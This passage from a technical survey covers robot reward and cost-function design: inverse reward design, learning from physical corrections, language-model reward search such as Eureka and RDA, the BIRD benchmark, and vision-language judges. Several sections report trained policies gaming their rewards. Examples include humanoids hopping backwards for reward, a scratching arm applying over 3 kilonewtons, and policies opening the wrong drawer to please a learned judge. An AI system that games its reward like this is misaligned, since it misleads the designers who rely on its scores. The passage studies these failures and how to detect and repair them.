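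Separate settings avoided most of these drawbacks. A learned classifier used the last two seconds of traffic to determine when to switch to the settings for dangerous situations. Collisions in ordinary scenes stayed at 4.6 percent, and the impact speed in the generated scenes was 10.9 metres per second. A shared-control designer could similarly change the inference only when one bottle stands behind another, keeping the original help with alignment everywhere else, but the robot would need a reliable way to recognise that arrangement.

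More than half of the generated scenes still ended in a collision, largely because the car could not change lanes. In most of the head-on and rear-end cases used for tuning, every combination of settings failed. In those cases the car needs a new ability, just as a robot arm that can't plan a route around a post needs a better planner before anyone adjusts its cost weights.

This is good evidence that tuning on discovered failures can reduce similar failures in simulation. However, it covers one simple planner, and Rempe and colleagues did not test whether a real car would crash less often. Repeated tuning can also overfit, producing settings that suit the known failures but not new ones. This risk is widespread, because all eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error.

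Users can also do some of the tuning. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) ran a pilot study that let users of an assistive arm adjust how it shared control with them. The users relied on their judgement instead of a written cost function, so nobody had to quantify comfort or authority. In the example of the arm at the wrong bottle, a user could turn down assistance that resists them, but the designer would still have to correct the goal inference.

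## Inferring the intended cost from designers' and users' corrections

When a designer repairs a cost function by hand, the robot minimises the new function as literally as it did the old one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot should instead treat the written function as evidence about the intended objective, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. They call the problem of inferring that objective inverse reward design.

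Suppose a designer tuned the arm's cost function on tables that held only two bottles. On those tables, a function that ignores glasses produces the same motion as one that penalises knocking them over. The designer may have written the function that ignores glasses only because it was shorter, so the robot should not conclude from it that glasses don't matter.

### How a written function counts as evidence

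Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write functions that make the robot behave well in the environments they tested. They use rewards, so a positive weight marks something good:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ])

Here w is the list of true weights, and φ adds up the features of the robot's path, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. E averages over the paths the robot might take in the training environments when it follows the proxy. The number β describes how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. When β is zero, the designer picks one at random, and when β is high, the designer almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a probability for each possible w.

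The proportionality sign leaves out the difficult part of the calculation. To get a probability, the program has to compare the designer's function with every other function they might have written, and solve a separate planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One compares the function with a random sample of alternatives. The other treats the robot's path in training as though the designer had demonstrated it β times, then applies inverse reinforcement learning, an established method for inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour.

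The path of a shared-control arm also depends on the person at the joystick. The program would have to simulate that person for every alternative cost function, and any error in the simulation would carry over into the inferred objective.

### A worked case

In the lava example, the designer had thought only of grass and dirt. In a version with invented numbers, the true weight of a lava square is −10, 0 or +10, each with a prior probability of one third. The designer can write either a function that penalises lava or one that ignores it. Detours carry no penalty.

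If the training environment has no lava, both functions produce the same path. The designer is then equally likely to write either one, whatever the true weight is, so the posterior equals the prior however many lava-free tests are run.

Now suppose that the designer sees a failure scenario in which the direct route crosses one lava square. If the function ignores lava, the robot crosses the square and earns the true weight w. If the function penalises lava, the robot goes around and earns 0. With β = 0.2, the probability that the designer penalises lava is

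1 / (1 + e^(0.2w))

| True weight of lava | Prior | Probability that the designer penalises lava | Posterior if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| +10 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The failure scenario is informative because the two functions now lead to different behaviour, so a designer who cares about lava has a reason to choose between them. The probability of a zero weight stays at one third because a designer who doesn't care about lava could write either function. If the designer penalises lava again in a second, separate failure scenario, the posterior moves to about 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01.

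The result depends on how reliable the robot assumes the designer to be. With β = 0.02, the first choice moves the posterior only to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Assuming the designer is reliable can also mislead the robot if the designer glances at the failure scenario, overlooks the lava and leaves the function unchanged. The robot then treats this as a choice to ignore lava, and the probability that lava is good rises to 0.59. A program that uses this method should therefore count a scenario only if the designer has watched what the robot does in it.

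### Cautious planning

Before the failure scenario, the average weight of lava is 0. A robot that plans with this average will cross lava to save a step, even though it has calculated that lava might be terrible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case by sampling possible weights from the posterior and picking the path that does best under the least favourable of them. In the example, that weight is −10, so the robot goes around the lava although nobody has told it anything about lava.

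Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding the same amount to the reward of every path should not change which one is best. One option is to set the reward of the starting position to zero under every sampled weight, but the robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. An assistive arm could therefore stop helping whenever something unfamiliar is on the table. Setting the reward of the average features from training to zero instead makes the robot tend toward the kind of path it took in training, and this option did best in a preliminary comparison.

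Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland by counting how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps added 5 percent lava. In the simplest version, where the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided lava that a robot following the reward literally went through. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target. The cautious robot went to a target where the two readings matched.

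The harder version had no lava feature. The robot observed each square as 50 noisy numbers, and the designer's reward came from examples of grass, dirt and target only. When the reward was a linear function of those numbers, the robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simple version. When a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three known kinds, all the methods did much worse. The classifier often labelled lava as one of these kinds, which removed the evidence that the square was unfamiliar. A camera system that labels every object on the table as a bottle or as part of the table would have the same effect.

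These designers were simulated, and the worlds were tiny. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the cautious robot avoids an unexpected pot of gold as firmly as it avoids lava. An arm built this way might refuse to go near an unfamiliar but harmless object, such as a folded napkin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

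### One function for each environment

After a failure, a designer usually wants one revised function that works in the new scenario and in all the old ones. Changing a weight to correct one scenario often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate function for each environment. The program treats each function as independent evidence and multiplies the likelihoods, as with the two lava scenarios. The robot then plans with the posterior mean.

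They first tested this with 30 people recruited online, who set the weights for five grid maps by moving sliders. Each person did the task twice, once with a separate function for each map and once with a single function for all five. Another 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm moving past a seated person and a vase, setting four weights for the distance of the robot's hand from the person's head, their torso, the vase and the table.

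Across the two studies, separate functions took 51.4 percent less time on average. They also led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. In the grid study, the average rating for ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

Some of this gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from writing separate functions for the environments. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the single function that people had written for all the environments. This lowered its regret, but the separate functions still did better.

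The advantage depends on the environments. In follow-up studies on grid maps with five kinds of terrain, writing separate functions helped when each map contained three or four kinds. It made little difference when each map contained only two, because the task was easy either way, or all five, because the designer had to balance them all at once. With three, seven or nine maps, the time saved was no longer statistically significant, although regret was still lower.

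In one of these studies, few combinations of weights produced the right path on some maps. Regret in new environments was lower after people had designed for these demanding maps, because getting the path right there reveals more about the true weights. But on these maps, separate functions no longer reduced regret significantly. Failure scenarios are probably demanding in the same way, so a designer who works through them one at a time should expect to learn a lot from each but may not save much effort.

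Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot was meant to take. Real designers must choose the path themselves, and the studies do not show how well the method works when designers are unsure or change their minds.

### Letting the robot choose the question

A designer who stops at the first function that works reveals only which behaviour they consider best. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) get more information by asking the designer to compare imperfect functions.

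Their example is a program that buys plane tickets for Alice. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, she adjusts the weights for price and stopovers until the program picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available. She never notices that she has left out overnight flights, and the program later buys her one. With active inverse reward design, the program would have offered her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One picks a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but her preference for the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

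The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer would reduce the program's uncertainty on average. It can offer a short list of complete functions, or fix most of the weights and let the designer set the remaining one or two. Answering the second kind of question is like moving a slider and watching how the robot's behaviour changes.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a choice among 100 flights and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. They simulated the designer's answers and measured regret in 100 new environments. At first, the program learned most from a single question that offered every possible function. But after as few as five questions, short lists chosen at random did better than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the lists for their information gain improved the results substantially. The simulated designer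 made errors at a fixed rate however long the list was. Real people may find it harder than the simulated designer did to compare two bad options, or they may do better with a short list than a long one.

This method cannot find the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. If the map has no lava, two cost functions that differ only in the weight they give lava produce the same path, so the designer's answer contains no information about that weight. The program has to add lava to the map to learn it.

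In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the designer writes a reward, the robot proposes the new environment from which it would learn most about the true reward, and the designer revises the reward to work there. In the worked case, the robot starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the weight of lava. A lava-free map would not reduce this uncertainty, while the failure scenario would reduce it by about 0.32 bits whichever function the designer writes, so the robot would propose the failure scenario.

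In their test task, a simulated car had to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, and varying the positions of the cars and cones gave about 274,000 possible development environments. With simulated designers, proposing the most informative environment led to lower regret than proposing random environments or the most crowded ones. One of the proposed scenes was a nearly empty road on which the current reward made the car crash.

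He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each of the three ways of choosing environments. In new scenes, the rewards from the informative environments caused the fewest violations on average, across seven kinds that included collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The experts also gave the worst ratings to the driving in some proposed scenes where the car committed none of these violations but, in several cases, narrowly missed another car. A search for violations would have discarded these scenes as successes, whereas He and Dragan's method needs no measure of failure.

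This method needs a lot of computing and a model of the designer, which the failure searches in simulation don't need. For each proposal, the program solved 32,000 planning problems, one for each pairing of 500 possible rewards with 64 candidate environments. This took four minutes for the simplified car. At the speed Fontaine and Nikolaidis achieved when simulating their arm on 100 parallel processes, one proposal would take about an hour.

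The designer can also add a feature partway through, such as contact with a glass. The program then reinterprets all the earlier rewards with the new feature included. Rewards that the designer wrote for tables without a glass give no information about this feature's weight, so the lack of a glass penalty in them does not count against adding one now.

### A user's push as a correction

Users, like designers, correct robots, often while the robot is moving. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, give the example of an arm that carries a mug too high above a table. When a person pushes the arm down, a conventional robot yields like a spring and rises again as soon as they let go, so they have to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues instead had the robot treat the push as evidence that its objective was wrong.

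The robot first estimates the path the person wanted by bending its own planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the two paths. For a cost function, the update is

new weights = old weights − α · (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. Pushing the mug down reduces its height along the path, so the cost of height goes up and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

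Ten people tried this on a real arm. They had to keep a cup upright, hold it closer to the table and steer it around a laptop. When the robot learned, they pushed less hard and for less time, and it came closer to the desired motion. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.70 to 5.10. They did not find the learning robot easier to predict, and one said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode".

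The comparison favoured the learning robot because the other robot always returned to a path that the experimenters had deliberately made wrong. The learning robot also had to learn about only two features in each task, its speed and the one that mattered, so it could learn the right behaviour from almost any sensible push.

With more features, a push can also teach the robot something the person did not intend. Suppose someone pushes a feeding arm away from their face and accidentally lifts it too. The closeness feature falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the height feature rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If α is 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3, as the person intended, but the weight on height falls by 0.2, and the spoon travels higher from then on. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call this unintended learning in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. They propose updating only the weight of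 the feature that best matches the correction, which here is closeness. This would fail if the person wanted to change both features.

Shared control makes corrections even harder to interpret because the person is constantly moving the joystick. In the mug example, the robot works alone until the person intervenes, so any push suggests that something is wrong. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues for interpreting successive corrections together. For example, if a user pushes the arm around a glass and then back toward the bottle, the second push on its own could look like a wish to be near the glass.

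If a robot used hindsight optimization and could also change its costs, it could interpret any push as information about either the user's goal or the costs. Someone who pushes away from the near bottle may want the far one, or may want to reach the near one from a different side. If the robot wrongly changed its costs, the mistake could affect the next meal, because the costs would persist between reaches while the estimate of the goal starts afresh each time.

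### When no known objective explains the push

All of these methods choose among objectives that the robot can already represent. If the user corrects the robot to protect a glass and the robot has no feature for glasses, it will still find the best explanation its features allow, which will be wrong.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot can check whether any of the objectives it knows explains a person's input well. The robot estimates β, which here describes how closely the input follows an objective. If the input looks random under every objective, the estimate of β is low, and the robot concludes that none of them explains the input well.

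For a push, they compare the person's effort with the smallest effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ · (effort² − smallest effort²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose there are two directions, λ is 1, and the robot's only feature is height above the table. A push of 1 downward and 0.3 sideways has a squared effort of 1.09. A push of 1 straight down would have had the same effect on height with a squared effort of 1, so β is 2 / (2 · 0.09), or about 11. If the person pushes 1 downward and 2 sideways to get around a glass, the squared effort is 5 and β is only 0.25, because the robot has no feature that accounts for the sideways push.

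The robot then converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, using earlier pushes for which the experimenters knew whether they did. The lower this probability, the less the robot updates its weights. In one example, a person kept turning a mug upright, but height was the robot's only feature. A robot with a fixed β learned a preference about height that the person did not have, and its motion began to oscillate. The robot that estimated β hardly changed its weights and moved smoothly. It still carried the mug at the wrong angle, because the method can detect that a feature is missing but cannot identify it.

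Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the check can fail to detect a missing feature. An input may be caused by something the robot's features don't capture and still fit one of them fairly well, which becomes more likely as the number of features grows. The opposite error is a particular worry for assistive arms. The pushes of someone with a tremor look inefficient under every objective, so the robot might keep treating them as unexplained by its features and never learn what the person wants. Estimating each user's normal β could reduce this problem, but it would require examples of that person steering toward known goals.

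*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea to shared control. When none of the robot's known intents explains the user's input, the robot gives back control, watches the person do the task unhindered, and learns the new intent for next time. In a case study and a user study, the method performed well on known tasks and better than earlier shared-control methods on new ones. BlenDAgger does this more gradually by adjusting the share of control.

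Giving back control would have helped in the wrong-bottle failure only if the robot had detected a problem, but it inferred with high confidence that the push was weak because the person had arrived. For someone who cannot easily steer alone, giving back control also removes assistance during an unfamiliar task, and the robot would then learn from the person's least assisted and probably worst steering.

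### Wrong assumptions about what the person could have done

Every inference in this section depends on comparing what someone did with what they could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the robot is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

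Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by whether the best option was available to the person or only imagined by the robot, and by whether the robot left out real options, added false ones, or did both. They ran 24 simulated cases of each kind in small grid worlds with lava, and measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options.

| Best option available to the person? | The robot's error | Average regret |
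|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some imaginary | −0.001 |
| No | Too many options | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some imaginary | 2.059 |

A negative value means that the mistaken robot did slightly better. The median was zero in every row, so most errors did not matter. The large average in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, including one with a regret of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person picked the least bad of several poor routes, but the robot compared that choice with imagined alternatives that were all better. It therefore inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava, when the person wanted to avoid them.

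Freedman and colleagues drew these sets of options at random, which is not how people's limitations arise. They also tested one realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected the better route, and its regret was 0.666.

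The weak user at the near bottle fits the fourth row of the table. The user cannot give a full push, the clearest signal for the far bottle, and the robot interprets the lack of one as a choice. A robot could make the same error with a designer. If the software lets the designer adjust only three weights, and the robot assumes the designer could have written any function, the robot will conclude too much from what was left out.

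Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers choose a large imagined set, since the errors with too many options did far less harm than the mixed ones. This is reasonable when nothing is known about the person, but the large set causes the problem for a user with weak hands. They also recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default when someone does something its model treated as impossible. But a strong person can always push weakly, so this check would never detect the weak user.

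## Letting language models and learned judges revise the function

Inverse reward design still requires a person to write or compare the functions, but language models can now do much of that work. The model proposes a reward, a simulated robot learns from it, a program or a judge scores the behaviour, and the model revises the reward. People have long followed the same loop by hand, calling it iterative reward design. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 percent called their own rewards suboptimal.

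The robots in these experiments learn by trial and error instead of planning from a written cost function. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that chooses the robot's actions.

### One round of Eureka

Eureka gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows one real round, in which a simulated arm learns to press a button:

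1. The language model wrote eight reward functions as Python code, and all eight passed an initial check.
2. The program trained a separate policy on each function for a million simulation steps.
3. The best policy pressed the button in 89 percent of tests, and the worst never did.
4. Eureka kept the function behind the best policy and dropped the other seven.
5. The language model received a record of how each term of that function, such as those for reaching, pressing and centring, had changed during training. It used the record to write a revised version.

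The language model is given a record of each term's value during training because a success rate cannot show which term to change. If the reaching term rises early in training and the pressing term stays near zero, the arm is getting to the button without pushing it. When Ma and colleagues gave the language model only the task score, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

All eight functions came from the same model and description, yet their success rates ranged from 0 to 89 percent. A designer who writes one plausible function and trains on it cannot tell where in that range its success rate will fall.

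### What automation offers

Ma and colleagues ran Eureka with 16 candidates per round for five rounds, and repeated the search five times for each task. Its rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which makes the result more impressive. But Eureka selected its rewards using the same task score that was later used to compare them with the human rewards. The result shows that a wide search guided by the right score beats an expert's single function, but an expert who tested 80 candidates against the same score might also have improved.

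Eureka can also start from a reward written by a human. Ma and colleagues found that it improved on the human reward in every task where they tried this, even when that reward was poor. They suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but worse at turning them into a reward. If so, a designer could list the glass, the face and the joystick, and let Eureka search for the formula.

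The search uses computing time instead of the designer's time. On the humanoid tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one search took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor because it trained 40 policies.

### Judges that watch the robot

Eureka needs a score from the benchmark, such as whether the button went down. Researchers call methods that use this score supervised. Unsupervised methods don't use it, and many rely on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, to rate what the robot did.

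*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduces RDA, an unsupervised method for catching robots that complete a task in the wrong way. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package instead. The success rate did not reveal this because the package still reached the target.

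RDA splits the instruction into steps, and the judge scores each step from video and explains the score. In one run, the humanoid pushed the box with its torso. The judge gave the step "place both hands on the rear face of the box" a score of 0.5 and reported that the hands were barely touching it. The language model then multiplied the reward for moving the box by

min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

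If the contact is 0.8 for the left hand and 0.1 for the right, the average is 0.45 but the minimum is 0.1. Until the humanoid uses both hands, it now earns only a tenth of the reward for moving the box.

The humanoid was already delivering the package every time when its score for following the instruction was only 0.30. Further rounds raised that score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. However, a second vision-language model assigned the score, and the same company made both this model and the one that guided the search. A fault that neither model detects would not lower the score.

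A broader test gives reason to doubt such judges. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 vision-language models rate progress in 2,831 recordings of real robots on a five-point scale, and no model did well on every kind of task. In a separate simulation, they found that more accurate judges led to better policies (correlation 0.83). They still see a need for such judges, because otherwise people must label every attempt or engineers must tune rewards by hand.

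### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

Papers on these methods use different tasks, language models and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing the methods under matched conditions. The BIRD team, from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compared six published methods on up to 21 tasks from four collections. These are Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects; Gym MuJoCo, which has simple moving bodies; Assistax, where an arm cares for a patient; and HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks and crawls.

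REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards instead of keeping a single winner, did best overall and fell behind RDA only on HumanoidBench. No other method was consistently better than the rest. RDA, the only unsupervised method of the six, was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, perhaps because success there is hard to judge from images.

The team also switched on 30 design choices one at a time in up to three of the methods, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

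- showing the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback before passing it on
- ranking candidates by task success
- testing each policy as it was when it earned the most of its own reward, instead of at the end of training

Most of the other 26, including several of the team's own ideas, had small or uncertain effects. Some may still help on other tasks, since the team tested them on only nine. But the result counts against elaborate search procedures, as does a follow-up in which the team changed RDA one choice at a time, trying 24 configurations on four tasks. The resulting method and a supervised version of it took the top two places across all 21 tasks. The supervised version, which came first, differs only in using the benchmark's own reward to rank candidates instead of a vision-language judge.

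The BIRD team also measured how far four of the methods' rewards were from the hand-written reward supplied with each task. On Meta-World, the distance shrank significantly over five rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and grew in 10. A smaller distance did not predict a better score. This agrees with the reward design problem, where only the resulting behaviour counts. It also means that these searches do not infer what the designer wanted, which is the aim of inverse reward design.

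### Do high scores mean good behaviour?

Two members of the BIRD team watched 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully the robot completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the clips rank in the same order by either measure.

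| Collection | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different explanations. On Assistax, people's ratings were higher than the benchmark's scores because people saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often could not tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, their ratings were lower because the benchmark rewards staying upright and moving forward even when the motion doesn't look like walking. The team wrote two simple programs that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards and rocking in place. The human ratings are therefore probably a worse measure than the benchmark on Assistax, but a better one on HumanoidBench.

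The figures are rough. Both raters were authors of the paper and knew its purpose, and only 24 clips had completion ratings from both. For Assistax, the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0.76. One language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards in the main comparison, so another model might have produced different failures. The evidence that some high-scoring robots behave badly is much stronger than the evidence about how often they do, because a single clip of a humanoid hopping backwards is enough to show that it happens.

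The scratching robot that pressed on a simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons came from one of these searches. The reward supplied with the task already included terms for contact force, yet the robot scored well on it, possibly because the reward is summed over an episode of 1,000 steps. A brief spike in force changes that total very little, although the patient would feel the peak. The same robot did poorly on a separate Assistax reward for human preferences, so comparing the two scores would have given a designer some warning.

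A video judge would probably have missed the force, as would a person watching the same video. The BIRD paper recommends giving judges measurements such as speed along with the images. Its unsupervised method does this but did not produce consistently successful and natural behaviour on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

The team found another weakness in the vision-language judge. Its ratings of poor policies were about as close to the benchmark's scores as human ratings were, but its ratings of high-scoring policies were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. The judge's guidance therefore gets less reliable as the robot improves.

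### Training directly on a judge's score

Engineers can also skip writing reward code and use the judge's score as the reward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a judge for this purpose on over a million recordings. With its scores, a real arm's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 percent in 45 minutes or less. They also reported that a rival judge, RoboReward, often gave the top score to a robot that picked up the wrong object.

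Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found the same weakness in Robometer. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. They counted a wrong-object failure if it failed to do this and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further open. They started from a policy that succeeded in 17.2 percent of tests and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent, then trained copies of it on different rewards. For comparison, some copies learned from the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

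| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The last figure, 1.6 points, is within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and training method were the same in every row, so the judges caused the extra failures. The pattern also appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials for each reward, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.0 percent for those trained on the simulator's measurement and 8.3 percent for the starting policy.

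An engineer who watched only the success rate would have seen it rise and concluded that training was working.

#### Why the judge looked accurate

Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But in most failures the robot had made little progress, and those are easy to recognise. The 424 failures in the test included 352 of this kind, and successes outscored them 91 percent of the time. Against the 72 wrong-object failures, successes won only 54 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The weighted average is

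0.83 · 0.91 + 0.17 · 0.54 ≈ 0.85

so the overall figure hides the judge's inability to tell the drawers apart.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect on training with a standard formula. If training raises the score while keeping the policy close to where it started, each behaviour's new share is proportional to

old share · e^(score/β)

A smaller β allows the policy to change more. The table applies the formula to the drawer, giving each run the average score for its outcome. With β set to 0.5, the policy changes roughly as much as Luo and colleagues measured.

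| Outcome | Share before | Average Robometer score | Share from the formula | Measured share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Robometer scored successes slightly above wrong-object failures, but training still made wrong-object failures more common. Both outcomes scored far above the other failures, so both became more common as those failures declined. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average of the behaviours it can replace.

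#### Checking and repairing the judge

An engineer can therefore test a judge before training on it by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes, and checking whether any harmful outcome scores above the behaviours it competes with. In the studies by Luo and colleagues, this took between 120 and 512 runs, while a single training run used 5,040. The check was right in all nine studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube that stood next to a similar decoy. The check predicted a problem for one arrangement of the cubes, and training with that arrangement raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 percent.

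The check finds only the kinds of failure that someone has labeled and that the starting policy already produces. For example, if the starting policy never touches the patient's arm, there is no data on how the judge scores pressing too hard.

Gentler training did not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures kept growing as the policy moved away from its starting point. Withholding reward whenever another object moved also failed, because successful runs often nudged the other drawers. The problem was solved by returning every object the instruction did not name to its original place in the simulator and re-rendering the images for Robometer to score. The upper drawer appeared shut in these images, so opening it earned nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase measurably.

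This repair keeps the robot from getting credit for moving the wrong object, but it would be risky for the arm and the bottles because it also hides evidence of damage. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the right bottle, the program stands the glass up again before the judge sees the images.

### When feedback repairs the objective

Feedback from a failure improves the objective if it contains something that the old reward lacked and the judge can perceive. The humanoid's torso was visible on video, so a judge could report it and a language model could write a term for hand contact. People can also supply the missing information. Ma and colleagues had a person describe how a simulated humanoid's running should change, and the language model revised the reward accordingly. The new gait was slightly slower, so a search guided by speed alone would have rejected the revision, but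 most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

If a vision-language model used as the judge cannot distinguish failure from success, for example because it confuses two drawers, more rounds of revision only make the robot better at scoring well with that judge. This error is harder to find than one in reward code because it is in the judge's neural network, which a designer cannot check by reading, as they could check whether the code penalises force.

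Shared control makes candidate functions easier to test. The simulator specifies which bottle the simulated person wants, so it can measure success without a visual judge. Hindsight optimization also plans directly from the cost function, so no policy needs training for each candidate. At the speed Fontaine and Nikolaidis achieved, testing 40 candidate functions on 250 failure scenarios each would take about 20 minutes. This estimate assumes that planning with the new functions is as fast as with the original, whose value function has a simple formula. A language model that writes code freely may produce cost functions whose value functions have no such formula.

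A designer might still want a visual judge for qualities that no simulator measures, such as whether the arm's approach looks alarming. But it could easily repeat the drawer mistake. An arm resting at the near bottle looks like a success to anyone who doesn't know that the person wanted the far one, and a camera pointed at the table doesn't show how hard the person is pushing the joystick. The designer would have to give the judge the intended goal and the joystick record, then use the known failures to check that it scores a stuck arm well below one that reaches the far bottle.

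## Testing the revised function

Fontaine and Nikolaidis deleted the linear part of the cost, reran two failures and saw the arm reach the right bottle both times. Nikolaidis later described this as refining the cost function to prevent the robot from failing. The two reruns are good evidence about the cause of those failures, but the revised function also has to work on other tables and with other ways of steering. A designer can check this in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

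1. Rerun the scenario that prompted the change.
2. Rerun the earlier failures, along with a sample of runs that used to go well.
3. Search afresh for failures of the revised robot.
4. Test on scenarios that played no part in the tuning.
5. Test with people.

At the speed Fontaine and Nikolaidis achieved in simulation, rerunning 250 old failures takes about half a minute and searching 10,000 scenarios takes about 20 minutes, so most bad revisions can be caught before they reach a person. Step 2 includes old successes because a repair can do harm in ordinary use, as Rempe and colleagues found when they added dangerous scenes to the tuning of their simulated car. Completion times are worth comparing too, because a reach that slows from 4 seconds to 9.5 still passes a test with a ten-second limit.

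### Why the old archive is not enough

A quality diversity search tests one robot. In Nikolaidis's framework, the search varies the surroundings and the simulated person while the robot follows a fixed policy, so the archive describes only that robot.

Rerunning the archived failures is too easy a test of the revised function. Suppose a revision fixes some scenarios but causes an equal number of new failures in others. The rerun would show only the fixes, because every archived scenario had already failed, and the designer would see an improvement where there was none. A new search is needed to find the new failures.

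Rewards learned from data have a similar problem. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) point out in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that such a reward can be accurate on that data and still produce a bad policy, mainly because optimisation changes which situations the agent gets into. Runs of the old robot have the same limitation, since the revised robot will take the arm to other places.

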